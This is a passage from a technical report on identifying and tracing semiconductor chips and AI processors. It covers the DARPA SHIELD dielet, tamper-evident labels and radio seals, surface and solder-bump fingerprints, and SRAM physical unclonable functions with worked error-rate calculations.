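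By January 2019, DARPA was testing two prototypes and still aiming for a cost of one cent each, according to Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019). Serge Leef, who ran the programme by then, was more confident in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*. He said the dielet cost less than a cent and had reached technology readiness level 6, roughly a prototype that works in realistic conditions. DARPA was looking for partners to put it into use, and a large defence contractor was considering it. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* now lists the programme as complete. No company appears to have announced a commercial chip containing the dielet.

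The cost of everything around the dielet may be part of the reason. In SRI's plan, chip makers would ship their products to a separate facility, which would install the dielets and send the products on. Someone would also have to run the servers and supply buyers with readers. That is a lot of expense to protect a $2 chip, though it would be negligible for a $23,000 GPU. But NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs already have their own keys, so the dielet would mainly help with dead or loose ones. The inspector would probably have to remove the cooler to get the probe close enough.

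### Labels and seals

Tamper-evident labels might have slowed the alleged sticker swap before the Super Micro inspection, if a hair dryer couldn't loosen them without leaving signs of tampering. A forger could still have printed copies unless the labels contained something that a forger can't print.

EUIPO, the European Union's intellectual property office, describes a label with a coating that shrinks as it dries and forms random wrinkles. A special reader turns the wrinkles into a code and compares it with codes in a database. The startup DUST Identity uses microscopic diamond dust for the same purpose, in coatings or stickers, according to Route Fifty. A random pattern makes the label hard to copy, but someone could still move the label to other hardware. A coating sprayed across the joint between a chip and its board would be better than a sticker, because separating the chip from the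 board would tear the pattern.

Wear is another problem. Physics World's *AI-assisted photonic detector identifies fake semiconductor chips* reports that optical tags made from tiny metal structures can degrade in high temperatures, and that people can rub off tags printed on packaging, by accident or on purpose. An inspector must then decide whether a damaged tag is evidence of tampering. Researchers at Purdue University have embedded gold nanoparticles in the packaging and written software, called RAPTOR, to tell tampering from ordinary damage. But Semiconductor Digest reports that they simulated the tampering, so it is unclear how well the software would work on a package that someone had actually ground down.

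A seal can also cover a whole machine. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes a system that sends radio signals through a computer case and checks for changes in how they travel. A robot pushed a needle 20 millimetres into the case at each of 250 positions. The system detected every insertion when it used a range of frequencies 7 gigahertz wide, but narrower ranges made misses more likely.

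Removing a GPU baseboard would disturb the signals far more than a needle does, so the method could work well as a seal on an AI server. Replacing a broken fan would probably trigger it too, so the inspector would need a reliable record of repairs.

Other sensors protect a single package. *Goos-Hänchen-Shift Photonic Sensor for Nanometer-Scale Delayering and Tamper Detection in Semiconductor Packages* (2026) describes one that detects when someone removes a few nanometres of material. It measures the small sideways shift of a light beam that reflects inside the package. Grinding off a top marking removes far more material than that, so a sensor in the right place should detect it, though the sensor couldn't identify the chip.

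### Fingerprints of packages and boards

Instead of attaching a tag, a maker can record the random physical details of the part itself. In *COUNTERFOIL*, Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb identify chips from the surface features of their moulded plastic packages, using inexpensive cameras. They tested the method on more than 100 chips and found it reliable in a variety of settings. To simulate wear, they put chips in a rock tumbler with silicon carbide polishing grit. They also concluded that a forger who stole the exact mould used for a genuine package would have limited success. This implies that much of the useful texture comes from something other than the mould.

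*Chip-Surface Based Visual Authentication* (2024) uses video of light reflecting off the chip's surface and reports an equal error rate of 0.0008. At that setting, the system wrongly rejects 8 in 10,000 genuine chips and wrongly accepts the same proportion of fakes. In a shipment of 10,000 chips that includes 100 fakes, it would wrongly flag about 8 genuine chips, far fewer than the image-recognition system that Lodge and colleagues describe. The comparison is a little unfair because the surface method relies on a stored record of each genuine chip, while the other system has to recognise fakes it has not encountered before.

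Sanding or recoating the surface destroys this kind of fingerprint. A buyer may not mind, since a remarked chip will fail the check and can be rejected, but an investigator can no longer use the fingerprint to trace where the chip was first sold. A maker could reduce this risk by also recording the underside of the package, which a counterfeiter has less reason to sand. The method might need changes for graphics processors such as the RTX 4090's, which have a bare die on top instead of moulded plastic.

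Circuit boards can also be fingerprinted by their fiducial marks, the small targets that assembly machines use to position components. Each mark has slight irregularities that differ from board to board. *Label-/tag-free traceability of electronic PCB in SMD assembly* (2018) used these to identify all 115 boards in its sample as they went through an assembly line, although the process changed the boards' surfaces. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

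An inspector could use such a record to expose a dummy server with a genuine sticker, because its board wouldn't match the maker's photograph. The inspector would have to open the server to check, and the board fingerprint wouldn't help find a processor that someone had moved to a new board.

*BumpPrint* (2026), a conference presentation from October, uses an acoustic microscope to image the tiny solder bumps inside the package and treats their natural variation as the chip's fingerprint. Sanding the top of the package wouldn't alter the bumps, but the heat of a board transplant might soften or melt them. Anyone who wants to use this method on salvaged GPUs should first compare scans from before and after a transplant.

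The table shows what would destroy each identifier or leave it behind. Apart from the wear test on moulded packages, its entries are based mostly on where each identifier sits, not on published tests.

| Identifier | What destroys it or leaves it behind | What it should survive |
|---|---|---|
| SHIELD dielet | Crushing it or drilling it out | A false top marking, a board transplant |
| Random-pattern label | Peeling, heat or rubbing, depending on the label | Nothing reliably |
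| Moulded package surface | Sanding or recoating | Light wear, relabelling of the carton or board |
| Fiducial marks on a board | Scraping the marks, or a board transplant | Removal of stickers, factory soldering |
| Solder bumps in a package | Removing the die, perhaps strong heat | Sanding, a false top marking |

### Circuits with random start-up patterns

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose response depends on random variation in manufacturing. Static random-access memory (SRAM), a common type of fast memory, can serve as one. Each SRAM cell has two nearly identical halves, and tiny differences between them determine whether the cell starts up as a 0 or a 1. Most cells start the same way every time, so the start-up pattern of a block of memory is a fingerprint of the chip. The remaining cells sometimes start with a different value, so two readings of the same chip are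 rarely identical.

An inspector therefore counts the bits that differ between a new reading and the stored one, and accepts the chip if the count is low enough. Suppose the fingerprint has n = 128 independent bits and each bit has a probability p of differing. The count then has a binomial distribution, which *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) also assumes for repeated readings of a memory, with

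average = np and standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)).

If two readings of one chip's 128-bit fingerprint differ in 5 per cent of bits on average, that is 6.4 bits, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Two different chips have an even chance of differing on each bit, so they differ in 64 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7. A threshold of 32 differing bits is about ten standard deviations above the same-chip average and more than five below the different-chip average. The chance of rejecting the right chip is then less than one in a trillion, and the chance of accepting a wrong one is about 1 in 160 million.

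That is more than enough to check whether a chip is the one its label claims. Identifying an unknown chip is harder because the investigator has to compare it with every record. In a database of 100 million chips, the expected number of false matches would be about 0.6. Doubling the fingerprint to 256 bits and the threshold to 64 would cut this number to far less than one millionth.

Unlike the bits in this example, those in real chips can be biased towards 0 or 1. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, read the memory of 16 small Arduino boards about 175 million times over two years. About 63 per cent of the bits started as 1, so two boards differed in 46.8 per cent of their bits instead of half. Bits can also be correlated, for instance if neighbouring cells tend to start the same way. The table shows how much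 bias and correlation affect the 128-bit example.

| Assumption | Chance that two chips differ in 32 bits or fewer |
|---|---|
| Independent bits, 50% differ on average | 1 in 160 million |
| Independent bits, 46.8% differ on average | 1 in 3 million |
| Bits in 64 identical pairs, 50% differ on average | 1 in 26,000 |

The last row is an invented extreme case. It shows that the length of a fingerprint means little until someone has checked whether its bits are independent.

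Ageing was a small problem. Over the two years, the share of bits that differed from the first reading of the same board rose from 2.49 to 2.97 per cent, or from 3.2 to 3.8 bits in a 128-bit fingerprint. Wang and colleagues worked for Intrinsic-ID, a company that develops PUFs. Their boards ran at room temperature, so the results are weak evidence about a GPU that runs hot for years. However, they cite an earlier test that used heat and high voltage to speed up ageing, in which the error was still only 7.2 per cent, or about 9 bits in 128.

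Errors matter more when a device uses the pattern to make a secret key, because one wrong bit produces a different key. Designers can add an error-correcting code, which Wang and colleagues say can handle errors in up to 25 per cent of bits. Designers can also use only the most stable cells, but this requires more memory because the rejected cells go unused. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports that 1 per cent of selected bits flipped in normal conditions, 1.33 per cent at high temperature and 1.67 per cent after ageing. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) recommends choosing stable bits when first recording the chip's fingerprint, and using a longer fingerprint if necessary.

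Some PUFs accept many different challenges, and someone who collects enough answers can sometimes train a model to predict the rest. *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint* (2026) cites published attacks of this kind.

A PUF in the die survives remarking and stays with the processor when it is moved to another board. But as *Surface-Based Authentication System for Integrated Circuit Chips* (2024) notes, electronic PUFs work only while the chip does. The chips in a wrecked drone or dead GPU may therefore still have readable surface fingerprints after their PUFs have stopped working.

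### Recording the fingerprint before diversion

All these methods need enrolment, which means recording the fingerprint while the part is in trusted hands. A serial number can help with a trace that nobody planned for, because the maker may have written it on an invoice, but invoices don't record a package's surface texture. An investigator who finds an H100 in a Chinese laboratory and takes a perfect image of its solder bumps will have nothing to compare the image with unless someone scanned that processor before it disappeared.

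Inspectors can't enrol hardware that is already missing, but enrolment could help with processors that a known buyer still has. An inspector could photograph the boards on one visit and check on the next that they were the same boards. This would make it hard for the host to replace them with dummies between visits, but it wouldn't show whether the host had replaced some before the first visit. If inspectors had enrolled the alleged dummies in Company-1's warehouse, for example, the dummies would have matched on every later visit.

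The maker is the best party to photograph each board, before it leaves the factory. The maker also has to record which buyer received each unit, as it would for a registry of public keys. Photographing every board adds work and storage, and the photographs have to remain usable for comparison with ones taken years later on a different camera.

There is little sign that makers of data-centre AI processors use physical fingerprints or tamper-evident tags. The H100's documented identity is a key burned into fuses, not a PUF. Wang and colleagues report that Microsemi and NXP have sold products with SRAM PUFs, but neither company is a major maker of data-centre AI processors. An AI processor could contain a PUF that its maker doesn't advertise, perhaps to protect a stored key. No such maker is publicly known to enrol package surfaces, board marks or solder bumps, or to install SHIELD dielets,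 so investigators can't currently count on any of these to trace a missing GPU.
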